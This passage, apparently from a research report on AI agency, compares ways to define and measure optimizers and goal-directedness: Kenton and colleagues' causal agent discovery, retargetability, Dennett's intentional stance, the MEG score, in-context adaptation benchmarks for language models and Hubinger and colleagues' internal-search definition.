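and that of going left is 0.30. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, the values swap. They also swap if the ice makes the mouse slip more often than not.

| Chance of moving the chosen way | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Value of going right | Value of going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
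| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A mouse that wants the cheese will go right in the first and fourth cases and left in the second and third. A device that always goes right does equally well in the first case but still goes right in the others. The test therefore works even for a single choice between two options, where comparing description lengths doesn't help because there is nothing to compress.

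To make the definition exact, Kenton and colleagues distinguish two kinds of variables. *Object-level variables* describe what happens on one occasion: the direction the mouse chooses, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism variable*, which describes how its value is determined. The mechanisms here are the mouse's rule for choosing, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual location of the cheese.

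The mouse can adapt only to changes it is aware of. Suppose it repeats the task many times and learns from each trial. If an experimenter changes the cheese's usual location for all the trials, the mouse can find out, and the experimenter records what it does once it has finished learning. This is an intervention on a mechanism. Moving the mouse to the other square in a single trial is an intervention on an object-level variable, and it gives the mouse no chance to change its rule.

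The procedure for finding agents first changes one variable at a time, holding the others fixed, and draws an arrow from that variable to whatever responds. The mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the location of the cheese, so an arrow runs from each to the rule. Two further checks show which of these the mouse cares about for its own sake.

- **Remove the later effects of the outcome.** If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. Its position was only a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese has no later effects in this model, so the response to the cheese's location remains.
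- **Remove the effects of the choice.** If the mouse ends up in the same place whatever it chooses, it should stop responding to the location of the cheese. If its rule still changed, the change would have some other cause.

An arrow that passes both checks is called *terminal*. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. The procedure therefore labels the mouse's choice a decision and getting the cheese a utility, without anyone specifying this beforehand.

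The second check also gives a clear reason to exclude the thermostat. The thermostat's rule never changes, but someone might treat each switch of the heater as a new policy adopted in response to the weather. But if we disconnect the heater, the thermostat will still signal it to turn on whenever the room is cold. A person who knew the heater was disconnected would have no reason to keep doing this.

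The definition handles some of Filan's cases well. A liver would work the same way if healthy livers stopped helping people earn money, and evolution would have produced the same liver as long as healthy livers still helped people survive and reproduce. The liver therefore isn't an optimizer of its owner's bank balance, even if we count evolution as part of the system. The definition also assigns the right goal to Alice, who presses a button because she wrongly believes that it creates paintings. Every press so far has destroyed a painting, but we can see that she likes paintings because she stops pressing the button once she knows what it does.

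Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure labels everything correctly under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows. The second of these rules out the cases where something that isn't an agent passes, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the procedure will avoid labeling non-agents as agents in a system we know little about. The procedure can also treat two agents with the same utility as one, such as a person and a robot that tries to help them.

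The number of experiments also grows quickly with the number of variables. Tom Everitt, a coauthor of the paper, said in a discussion that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment, and that the main value of the work is conceptual. We can still ask what an experiment would show even if nobody can run it.

### Counting the creation process

A thermostat or a frozen policy fails the test on its own, but Kenton and colleagues count it as passing when it is considered together with its designers or its training process, which would have responded to the change. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

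Kenton and colleagues don't discuss the bottle cap, but the same reasoning classifies the cap together with its designers as an agent, because the designers would have made a wider cap if bottles had wider necks. The same goes for keys, corks and almost every other useful object. Even the rock in the pipe qualifies if a plumber picked it from a pile because it fitted, though a rock of the same size that rolled there by chance still doesn't.

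The procedure doesn't always distinguish a bottle cap alone from the cap with its designers, so we can't rely on it to show that only the two together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a model that includes a thermometer's blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct. The procedure labels the blueprint a decision and the correct reading a utility, which makes sense because a designer chose the blueprint to get correct readings. If we leave the blueprint out of the model, the procedure labels the thermometer itself a decision. Likewise, if we leave out the design of a bottle cap, it labels the cap's shape a decision that keeps the water in.

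Kenton and colleagues accept this dependence on the choice of variables. They point out that somebody did decide to produce that kind of thermometer. This is a reasonable reading of the label, but on that reading, labeling an object a "decision" doesn't show that the object itself decides anything.

Roman Leventov objected to Kenton and colleagues' account because most readers think of agents as physical systems and will find it very counterintuitive to count a system together with the process that created it. Ryan Carey raised a related problem in a discussion of their work, asking whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Everitt replied that evolution in a different kind of world would have given us a different reflex. He therefore attributed the decision to evolution, just as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He suggested a separate category of "proper agents", which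 are agentic in themselves. Humans belong to it because we can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

Restricting the definition to proper agents excludes the cap, the thermometer and the reflex. But it doesn't help Filan's engineer much, whether or not we include training. If we include it, every trained controller meets the definition, even one without a metric of its own. If we exclude it, the maze agent that learned to seek red objects may not meet the definition, because it wouldn't learn new controls if someone swapped left and right. Yet it would still find its way to red objects in new mazes, which is what worried the engineer.

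When a system can see its target, moving the target tests whether it works in many environments, but not whether it adapts. Suppose a frozen policy always moves toward the cheese it sees. If we move the cheese, the policy changes direction, which looks like adaptation. But its rule, "go toward the cheese", hasn't changed, and it would keep choosing the same actions even if they now moved it away from the cheese. To test adaptation, we have to change what the policy's actions do.

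In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat the question as one of how quickly a system adapts. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow warmer fur over many generations. Following Dennett, they distinguish adaptation by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. They also suggest measuring an adaptation's effectiveness by comparing performance with and without the change. With this approach, we no longer have to decide whether the designers are part of the thermostat. We can say that the thermostat doesn't adapt within a winter but thermostats may adapt over several product generations. However, bottle caps adapt at about the same speed, so the engineer would still have to choose a time limit for adaptation.

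### Adapting within a prompt

The verdict on frozen policies is harder to apply to language models. Their weights usually stay fixed during use, but their output depends on everything in the prompt, including records of their earlier actions and the results.

In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) base their definition of agency on that of Kenton and colleagues. It requires a system to generate actions toward an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They rate a thermostat's adaptation as "none" and a language model's as "contextual", because the model adjusts to the conversation without changing its weights. A robotic gripper that updates its own parameters ranks higher, and humans, who can reconsider their whole strategy, rank highest.

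*Reward Is Enough* (2025) argues that language models carry out reinforcement learning within the prompt. It cites an experiment in which a network with fixed weights faced new problems where the best options were the opposite of those in its training. The network still improved with experience, so it can't have simply repeated memorized choices.

In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) found much less sensitivity to rewards. They gave six small and mid-sized models five earlier attempts at a programming task, each with its reward, and then replaced the true rewards with random or reversed ones. The attempts with true rewards improved performance in 147 of 360 combinations of task and model, but true rewards worked better than both random and reversed ones in only 14 of those 147. Showing the models an earlier attempt mostly made them more likely to repeat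 it, whether it was good or bad.

That would be a poor result for an agent whose only information about its goal is the reward. But a programming task also comes with a description of what the program should do, and reversing the rewards doesn't change the description. A model that follows the description over a misleading reward may be pursuing the task sensibly.

An experiment in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) is a closer match to the mouse. A person or model sees one of four nonsense words, answers "left" or "right", and wins money if the answer is correct. Then all the correct answers reverse without warning. After a single mistake, a participant who understands that the rule has reversed can answer the other three words correctly, while one who learned each word separately has to relearn all four.

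In some sessions, the models recovered to about 80% accuracy after one mistake, and people to over 90%. However, Zeng and Wang selected these sessions for above-chance accuracy on the answer after the mistake, so the 80% partly reflects the selection. The frequency of such sessions is a better comparison, and they were much less common for models than for people. Among the openly available models, they were more common in the larger ones.

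Kenton and colleagues require a system to be aware of the change, and some recent tests separate noticing a change from adapting to it. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents computer tasks and then changed something that a successful solution had relied on. For example, a folder where the agent normally saves its work might become read-only. The goal stayed the same, and every task was still solvable. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5%, and the average over seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. Telling the agents what had changed, but not what to do about it, recovered a substantial part of the loss.

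Part of the drop therefore occurs because the model fails to work out what changed, which Kenton and colleagues wouldn't count against an agent. A model that still solves about three-quarters of the altered tasks, with fixed weights and no warning, adapts far better than a thermostat.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to discover hidden rules by experimenting. Partway through, the test replaced one of the relevant factors with another and reversed the effect of a second factor. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9 and the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 67.3. Leaving the rules unchanged raised the average score by 6.2 points but made almost no difference to GPT-6 Sol. For that model, most of the difficulty seems to be in learning the rules at all.

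These results show that a system with frozen weights can still pass the test. An agent's weights may also change while it works. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares agents that keep their experience in the prompt, agents that update their weights, and agents that do both. Adding weight updates by reinforcement learning raised average performance with every method of managing the prompt. For agents that update their weights this way, we can't cleanly separate the trained policy from the training process.

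The verdict also depends on what we mean by a policy. If a policy maps the whole history to the next action, a language model with frozen weights never changes its policy. Neither does any machine that runs a fixed program, even a program that learns. If a policy maps only the current situation to an action, the model changes its policy whenever something earlier in the prompt changes its response.

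This is part of Carey's objection, because applying the definition to a physical system requires us to say which of its variables are policies. Everitt answered by looking at repeated tasks. Suppose an algorithm repeatedly chooses between slot machines, and its choice in the second round depends on the payout from the first. If we leave the first round out of the model and keep only its influence, the payouts appear to affect the algorithm's rule for choosing, and that effect is the arrow the procedure tests for.

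This works if the task divides naturally into rounds. For an agent that works on one long project, somebody has to decide where each round ends. Leventov adds that people can change their whole policy after a single event, so there may be no point when learning has finished and testing can start.

### Changing the target

Flint calls a system *retargetable* if a small change to the system itself turns it into another optimizing system with a different target. The thermostat is highly retargetable, because turning the dial from 20 to 22 degrees is enough. The square-root program is also retargetable, because changing the 2 in its formula to a 3 makes it find the square root of 3.

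*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* makes the idea exact. A pattern p is robust for a goal if it reaches that goal in every context from a given set. Krakovna and Kumar then define p as

retargetable for a set of goals G if there is a set of contexts C such that, for every goal P in G, some small change to p gives a pattern that is robust for P within C.

A system is more retargetable if G contains more goals or more interesting ones, if the changes are smaller, and if C is larger.

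One of their examples is a *glider gun*, a pattern that keeps firing gliders in one direction. Suppose the gun is at the center of the board, and each of the four goals is to have a glider in a different quarter. We can reach any of these goals by rotating the gun, as long as nothing is in the way. Rotation is a small change if we measure the length of its description, but a large one if we count the cells that change.

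Their other example is a pattern that works as a Turing machine, a simple general model of a computer. The machine reads an input x from a tape and writes the result f(x). Each input x has a corresponding goal of having f(x) on the output tape. We can switch between these goals by changing the input, which is a small change by every measure they consider.

A pocket calculator would also pass, because pressing different keys makes it display different results. Even a block, the pattern that corresponds to a bottle cap, meets the definition. Suppose there are a thousand possible goals, each to have a block at a different place on the board. "Move it 100 cells to the right" is a very short description of a change, and on an otherwise empty board the moved block is already at its target. To exclude the block, we also have to require that the system reach each target from many states outside it.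 Retargetability can therefore strengthen a definition based on convergence but can't replace it.

It also leaves out some good candidates. We know of no change as simple as turning a dial that would make a tree grow into a different shape as reliably as it grows into a tree. A go network that proposes moves directly has its goal spread through its weights, so making it play chess would probably require retraining it. A program that searches through possible moves is easier to change, because we can keep the search and replace the rules and the scoring.

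Under a related proposal, a system counts as an optimizer if, for a wide range of other goals, describing how to modify it to achieve the goal is much shorter than describing a new system that does so. A toaster does not count, because its parts are of little use for anything except toasting. Someone objected that a chess program built from chess-specific rules and an opening manual would not count either. The proposer replied that any search or planning algorithm inside the program could be reused. However, a program without such an algorithm would still not count, however well it played.

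Krakovna and Kumar suspect that it is hard for a system to be both retargetable and robust. If a small change can give the system a new target, something in its surroundings may make that change by accident. For example, their Turing machine isn't robust to contexts that alter its input. They leave open the extent of this tradeoff.

The conflict between robustness and retargetability seems to depend on which disturbances we include. A thermostat is robust to weather and retargetable by its dial, and these properties conflict only if we count a child turning the dial as a disturbance. If the dial has a locked cover, only the owner can change the target. MacDermott and colleagues similarly describe robustness as adapting to changes in the environment and retargetability as adapting to changes in the utility. A person who starts saving for a car instead of a house adapts to a new utility, and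 can still cope with unexpected bills just as well.

Retargetability also doesn't identify which part of a system is the optimizer. Kenton and colleagues point out that intervening on almost any variable will change the outcome. We can retarget a ball in a valley by digging a deeper hole somewhere else, but that doesn't make the ground an agent.

A positive result would still be useful to Filan's engineer. If changing a few numbers inside the maze agent reliably sent it to blue objects instead of red ones without impairing its navigation, the engineer would have good evidence that those numbers specify its target. The engineer would learn much less from failing to find such numbers, because the target could be spread through the weights, as it probably is in the go network.

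## Repair by asking whether treating the system as an agent helps prediction

People who play chess against a computer predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win, usually without knowing anything about its code. But we learn nothing new about a bottle cap by assuming that it wants to keep water in the bottle. So we could count a system as an optimizer only if treating it as an agent makes it easier to predict.

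Daniel Dennett developed this approach over several decades, from *Intentional Systems* to the handbook chapter *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007). In *True Believers* (1981), he argues that a system really has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict it by assuming that it acts rationally on them, and that there is nothing more to having them.

### The lectern and the thermostat

Dennett raises the obvious counterexample himself. Suppose we treat a lectern as a rational agent that believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. We would then predict that it stays put, and it does. If one correct prediction of this kind is enough to make something an agent, everything is an agent.

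He excludes the lectern because attributing a belief and a desire to it doesn't improve our predictions. We already knew that it would stay where it was, and we made up the belief and the desire to match. Assuming that a chess player wants to win, however, does help us predict the player's moves. Most positions allow many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are any good, so the assumption rules out most of the possibilities before we know anything else.

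This test doesn't draw a sharp line. Dennett finds that treating a system as an agent helps a little with prediction even for clams, apple trees and lightning. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best, and used this to work out how to protect a water pump. Dennett thinks it would be hopeless to try to separate the systems that really have beliefs from those we only treat as if they did.

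He puts the thermostat near the bottom of the range. We can say that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, but nothing inside it is specific to temperature, so the same device could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it differently. Suppose we give it an eye that recognizes shivering people, enough geography to expect cold in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating rooms and strengthens the case for saying that it wants this room warm.

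The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests the related condition that attributing a goal should unify behaviors that otherwise have nothing in common. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and a physiologist is unlikely to find anything that these behaviors share and the animal's other behaviors lack. The thermostat seems to fail this condition, because a single mechanism already explains every time it closes its switch.

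### Observers who don't need goals

If the lectern fails the test because we already know what it will do, a chess computer should also fail for anyone who can work out its moves from its code. This is a version of Filan's objection that an optimizer with predictable flaws should still count as an optimizer, even if we have its source code.

Dennett discusses an extreme case of this, suggested by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians are so good at physics that they can predict everything people do from the movements of particles. To them, we are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. This would seem to imply that we have beliefs only from the point of view of observers as limited as ourselves.

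He answers that the Martians would miss a real pattern even if all their predictions were right. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and correctly predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. The pattern they would miss is that the broker could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the market would have carried on in the same way.

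He also imagines a prediction contest between the Martian and a human. A woman's husband phones to say he will be home within the hour and is bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human listener predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among much else, how the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away. A Martian with no concept of belief or desire would be unable to explain how the human succeeded without those calculations.

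Dennett holds that we can choose whether to treat something as an agent, but how well doing so predicts its behavior is an objective fact. A controller therefore doesn't stop being an agent when an engineer gets access to its weights. The weights give the engineer another way to predict what it will do, but the goal-based predictions are as good as before.

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) makes this more exact. Dennett considers a picture of 900 dots in ten rows, with alternating black and white bars ten dots wide. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If someone changes nine dots at random, we can still describe the picture as "alternating bars" plus nine exceptions. Each exception takes about 10 bits, so this description is much shorter than the list. On his account, a pattern is real if some description of it is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.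 Naming the picture doesn't count, because a system with a name for every possible picture needs names as long as the list. This also excludes most goals assigned after the fact, which work like names for the behavior they fit.

Dennett's most useful example for Filan's objection is in the Game of Life, which has a short rule that everyone can know. Someone could build a pattern of roughly 10 trillion cells that works as a general-purpose computer, and have it play chess against itself. An observer who applies the rule will predict every cell perfectly, but must update trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand steps to find the next move. An observer who realizes that the pattern is playing chess can look for a good move instead. This is less reliable, since the program may play badly or stray debris may break the pattern, but it takes almost no work by comparison.

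However, the lectern now qualifies again. If we check 900 times whether it has moved, "It wants to stay put" is much shorter than a list of the 900 observations, so it describes a real pattern. To exclude the lectern, we have to compare this description with a mechanical one, as Orseau and colleagues do. But then source code also counts as a competing description, and Filan's objection applies again.

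One repair is to compare how much work it takes to predict a system with and without attributing a goal to it. The lectern is equally easy to predict either way, and so is an empty board in the Game of Life, which stays empty. The square-root program needs more than 700 steps to get from 1 to 1.41421, while someone who knows its goal can get the answer from a pocket calculator. The engineer can easily run the controller in any one maze but would have to run it again for each new one, whereas "it goes to red objects" covers every maze, including those nobody has built yet. This comparison seems closest to what Dennett had in mind, though it makes a system's classification depend partly on which calculations take a lot of computation.

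### Measuring the gain over chance

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a formula they call *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It compares goal-based predictions with random guesses, not with mechanical descriptions.

We first choose a utility function. For each expected utility that some policy could achieve, we then find the most random policy that achieves exactly that much. This gives a range of noisy maximizers, from one that chooses at random to one that always chooses best. (The range also includes policies that do worse than random.) For a policy π, the score is

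MEG(π) = max over m of E_π [ Σ ( log₂ m(a | s) + log₂ n ) ].

Here m is one of the noisy maximizers, and m(a | s) is the probability it assigns to the system's choice a in situation s. There are n options, so log₂ n is what we gain by not having to guess at random. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does.

For a single decision, the noisy maximizers choose each option with a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected utility. If β is 0, all options are equally likely, and as β grows, the best option becomes almost certain to be chosen. Suppose a mouse chooses between left and right, and gets a utility of 1 for finding the cheese and −1 for missing it. If it chooses the correct side 75% of the time, the best-fitting β is about 0.55, which gives that side a probability of 0.75.

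| Behavior | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | log₂ 1 + log₂ 2 | 1 bit |
| Right 75% of the time | 0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 + log₂ 2 | 0.19 bits |
| Right half the time | log₂ 0.5 + log₂ 2 | 0 bits |
| Always wrong | log₂ 1 + log₂ 2 | 1 bit |
| A stone with only one option | log₂ 1 + log₂ 1 | 0 bits |

(The mouse's scores of 0.69 and 0.19 given near the start used natural logarithms and a mouse that was right 80% of the time. In bits, they are 1 and 0.28.)

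The mouse that is always wrong gets a full score because a negative β predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues think this makes sense if the score measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. They also suggest a version that gives negative scores to systems that do worse than chance. That version is better for our purposes, since an engineer would want to distinguish a controller that seeks doors from one that avoids them.

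The stone scores 0 only because it has a single option. Suppose we say that the rock in the pipe has four possible moves at each step, including staying put, and give it a utility of 1 for each of 100 steps during which it blocks the pipe. Staying put is the only best choice each time, so the rock scores 2 bits per step, or 200 bits in total, which is the highest possible score for 100 choices among four options. The lectern gets a full score in the same way, because MEG doesn't compare the goal with a simple mechanical rule.

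### When nobody knows the goal

An engineer with a new controller usually can't name its goal in advance. MacDermott and colleagues handle this by choosing a class of possible utility functions and taking the highest score any of them gives. The result depends heavily on what these functions may refer to.

The earlier example of a room that can be cold, OK or warm, with eight possible rules for when to heat it, shows this. Suppose the three temperatures are equally common, and the utility is 1 if the room is OK one step later and 0 otherwise. The thermostat scores 2/3 of a bit per decision, because knowing the goal lets us predict what it does when the room is cold or warm but not when it is OK. A switch that is stuck off is right for a warm room and wrong for a cold one, so it scores 0.

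If we instead allow any utility function of the next temperature, the thermostat's score rises to 1 bit, but so does the stuck switch's, because "the colder, the better" predicts its behavior perfectly. Six of the eight rules get the full score. The other two score 0 because their choices would require circular preferences. If the utility may also depend on the current temperature and the action, all eight rules get 1 bit, so the score no longer distinguishes between them.

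MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that, with a rich enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy is maximally directed toward its own actions. They conclude that we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces. To fix this, they let the utility depend only on variables other than the actions, such as the states of the environment. This helps, but the stuck switch shows that it doesn't exclude everything that should fail.

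They tested the measure in a small grid where an agent has to walk past a cliff to a goal square while wind sometimes blows it toward the edge. As they made the agent choose more of its moves at random, its score fell toward 0, both for the true goal and for the best goal a small neural network could find. Then they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge. The score for the true goal fell, because more policies do well at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence of trying. The score for the goal the network found stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal of reaching just those squares predicted this better than the true goal.

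The highest-scoring goal isn't necessarily the one the agent learned from. The neural network used to search for the best utility function may also fail to find it, in which case the true score is higher than the reported one. The score also depends on where the system spends its time, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if different first moves lead them to different parts of the environment.

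The liver is another reason to be cautious about which goal we infer. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system affects one thing only through another, it is at least as goal-directed toward the nearer thing as toward the more distant one. If a liver affects its owner's bank balance only through the owner's health, its score for health must be at least as high as its score for the bank balance. That seems right, but the same reasoning favors blood chemistry over health, as did the earlier suggestion about causal mediation.

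### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard test the measure on several awkward cases. Two came up earlier: the mouse in a grid without cheese, and the stone that can't move, which they imagine craving cheese. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores 0 for any utility that its decisions can't affect. This covers the missing cheese. It may also cover the stone, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, and even if it doesn't, the formula gives 0 for any system with only one option. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviors count as equally goal-directed toward the missing cheese. This seems harmless if we read the score as an amount of evidence, because watching a mouse in a grid without cheese provides no evidence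 about whether it wants cheese.

They are less sure about the black hole, because going left and going right may lead to different states that happen to have the same utility. The mouse's decision would then affect something the utility depends on, so the proof would no longer apply. But the formula still gives 0, because every policy has the same expected utility. The most random policy that achieves it is to choose at random, which predicts the mouse no better than chance. The case becomes a problem only when the utility is unknown. If we allow utilities that depend on the side, a mouse that always enters the black hole from the left gets a full score for wanting to enter from the left.

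The objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A tennis player may want to win the match, or to win it within a certain number of minutes. A mouse that wants cheese might or might not settle for cream cheese, or for the legal right to the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that we generally can't distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition added. The result about utilities that a system can't affect doesn't help here, because the mouse affects all of these. Likewise, when every door is red, the maze agent gets the same score for seeking doors as for seeking red objects.

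We can separate two goals by finding a situation in which they lead to different choices, such as a maze with blue doors. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does this with controlled changes to the environment and tasks that involve several goals, and also tests what the model represents internally. But there will always be other goals that lead to the same choices in every situation tested so far. The engineer only needs to distinguish goals that would lead to different behavior in the situations where the controller will be used.

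Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the measure assumes a single agent. Suppose two mice can see each other's decisions and choose at the same moment. Each decision then depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop and the calculation no longer works. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other must work out whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Game theory offers methods for such cases, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This seriously limits the measure's practical use for AI systems that work alongside people and other AI systems.

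### Whether language models use what they can do

A system can score badly because it lacks the ability to reach a goal, even if it is trying hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result).

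A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks, which are each 5 to 10 cm high. A random tower averages 15 cm and the tallest possible one averages 17 cm. Suppose one model measures the blocks well enough to average 16.8 cm but only averages 16.2 cm. It scores 0.67, because it gains 1.2 cm over a random tower when it could have gained 1.8 cm. Another model also averages 16.2 cm, but its poorer measuring allows no more than that, so it scores 1.

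The model can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block this is 0.8 cm, while four blocks differ from the next in size by only 1 cm on average, so measuring each block once is often not enough.

In a second task, the models received the block heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. A third task also required them to build the towers, with a 20% chance that each action would be replaced by a random one and a 20% chance of a distracting excerpt from Wikipedia. The fourth combined measuring, planning and building. To estimate each model's abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested the parts separately, for example by asking for the height of one block. They then ran 10,000 simulations of an agent that made the same errors in each part but otherwise chose as well as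 possible.

They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for each number of blocks (three, four or five). Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the results didn't settle whether those two fell short at all. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be.

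Goal-directedness did not always match ability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a given arrangement, but no better than the other models when it also had to plan the arrangement. No model solved this larger task perfectly, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

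The length of the conversation doesn't fully explain the shortfall. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they managed the whole task themselves. The method assumes that small tasks require less motivation than large ones, and that a model understands how the parts fit together. The transcripts mostly supported the second assumption, although the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The method is of more lasting interest than the scores, because all eight models are now far out of date.

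Rajcic and Søgaard think that separating ability from goal-directedness could in theory handle the stone and the black hole, but the formula doesn't do so by itself. If the stone can only stay put while the random baseline moves around, the stone always does as well as it can, so it scores 1 both for blocking a pipe and for unblocking it. If the baseline can't move either, the formula gives 0/0. This matters little to Everitt and colleagues, who wanted to measure how fully a model pursues the goal in its instructions. But for the same reason, the engineer can't use their test to find out whether a controller has a goal that nobody gave it.

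### How much depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt objective measurement partly because of Dennett's approach. They argue that if we attribute goals because doing so helps us predict behavior, several attributions may be equally valid. They would rather study how goal-directed behavior arises in realistic simulations of many agents, without first deciding what any agent's goal is.

Dennett accepts part of this. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman, Ella. Both usually predict her correctly, but they sometimes disagree, such as about whether she will order steak or lobster. When they bet on these cases, each wins some and treats the losses as noise. If neither can find a pattern in the losses that would improve their account, Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real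 beliefs. But it doesn't follow that every account is equally good. Brown and Jones could both get rich by betting on their predictions, which astrologers have never done with theirs.

McGregor and colleagues, who proved that every system is optimal for some goal and set of beliefs, likewise consider it a strength that their theory allows several interpretations of one system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* takes this idea furthest. It starts from four conditions for agency and argues that we can't check any of them without first making a choice that the system doesn't determine.

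- **A boundary.** A person's stick may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. With a neural network, we could draw the boundary around the whole network or only around its last few layers.
- **Being the source of its actions.** A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall that falls over gets its push from the wrecking ball. The method of Kenton and colleagues can find an agent with one choice of variables and none with another.
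- **A goal.** We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees wants it to be 20 degrees. We need some principle to call this goal meaningless.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs adapts if any change of output counts, and doesn't adapt if only a change of rule counts.

The paper's argument is philosophical so far, and it leaves an exact definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work. But the choices it describes are real, and several have already changed results in this report. The rock scores 0 or 200 bits depending on how many options we give it, and the stuck switch scores 0 or 1 bit depending on which goals we allow.

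A result can depend on a frame and still be a fact that anyone can check. Two engineers who agree on the options, the variables, the permitted goals and the test environments will calculate the same MEG score for the same controller. They can also compare frames by how well they predict, which *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* suggests as one possible way to choose between them. As Levine points out, when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do, and some answers will predict the next booking better than others. Similarly, an engineer who allows only goals about doors won't be able to make sense of the maze agent's behavior when the doors are blue, while one who also allows goals about colors can predict where it will go.

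## Replacing behavior with a test of internal workings

Every behavioral score described so far depends on which goals, options and test situations someone chose. The alternative is to look inside a system to see how it arrives at its outputs. Hubinger and colleagues take this approach, defining an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of options, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for ones that score high on an objective function the system explicitly represents.

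This definition excludes the standard counterexamples. Neither the bottle cap nor the rock in the pipe generates or compares options. The liver has complicated chemistry, but as far as anyone knows, no part of it compares possible responses by their effect on health or on a bank balance. The thermostat stores a target temperature but follows fixed rules instead of searching. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the bottle cap *has been optimized* but isn't an optimizer. The same is true of most image classifiers. Training searches through possible weights, but the finished classifier generally doesn't search when it labels a picture.

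Testing internal workings also means that a goal chosen after the fact can't make something an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues accept that even a brick has a "behavioral objective", which is to behave like that brick. But the brick doesn't represent this objective or search for ways to achieve it, so it isn't an optimizer.

Filan also sees agency as a mechanical fact about how a system works. But in a later review of the bottle cap post, Filan knew of no adequate definition of this kind.

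This test is hard to apply partly because "search" and "explicitly represented" are vague. The square-root program tries one value after another, each usually better than the last, and Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms that adjust weights this way as optimizers. But the program's code contains only the slope, 4x(x² − 2), not the function it minimizes, (x² − 2)². We can work out the function from the slope, up to a constant, so it's unclear whether the objective is explicitly represented.

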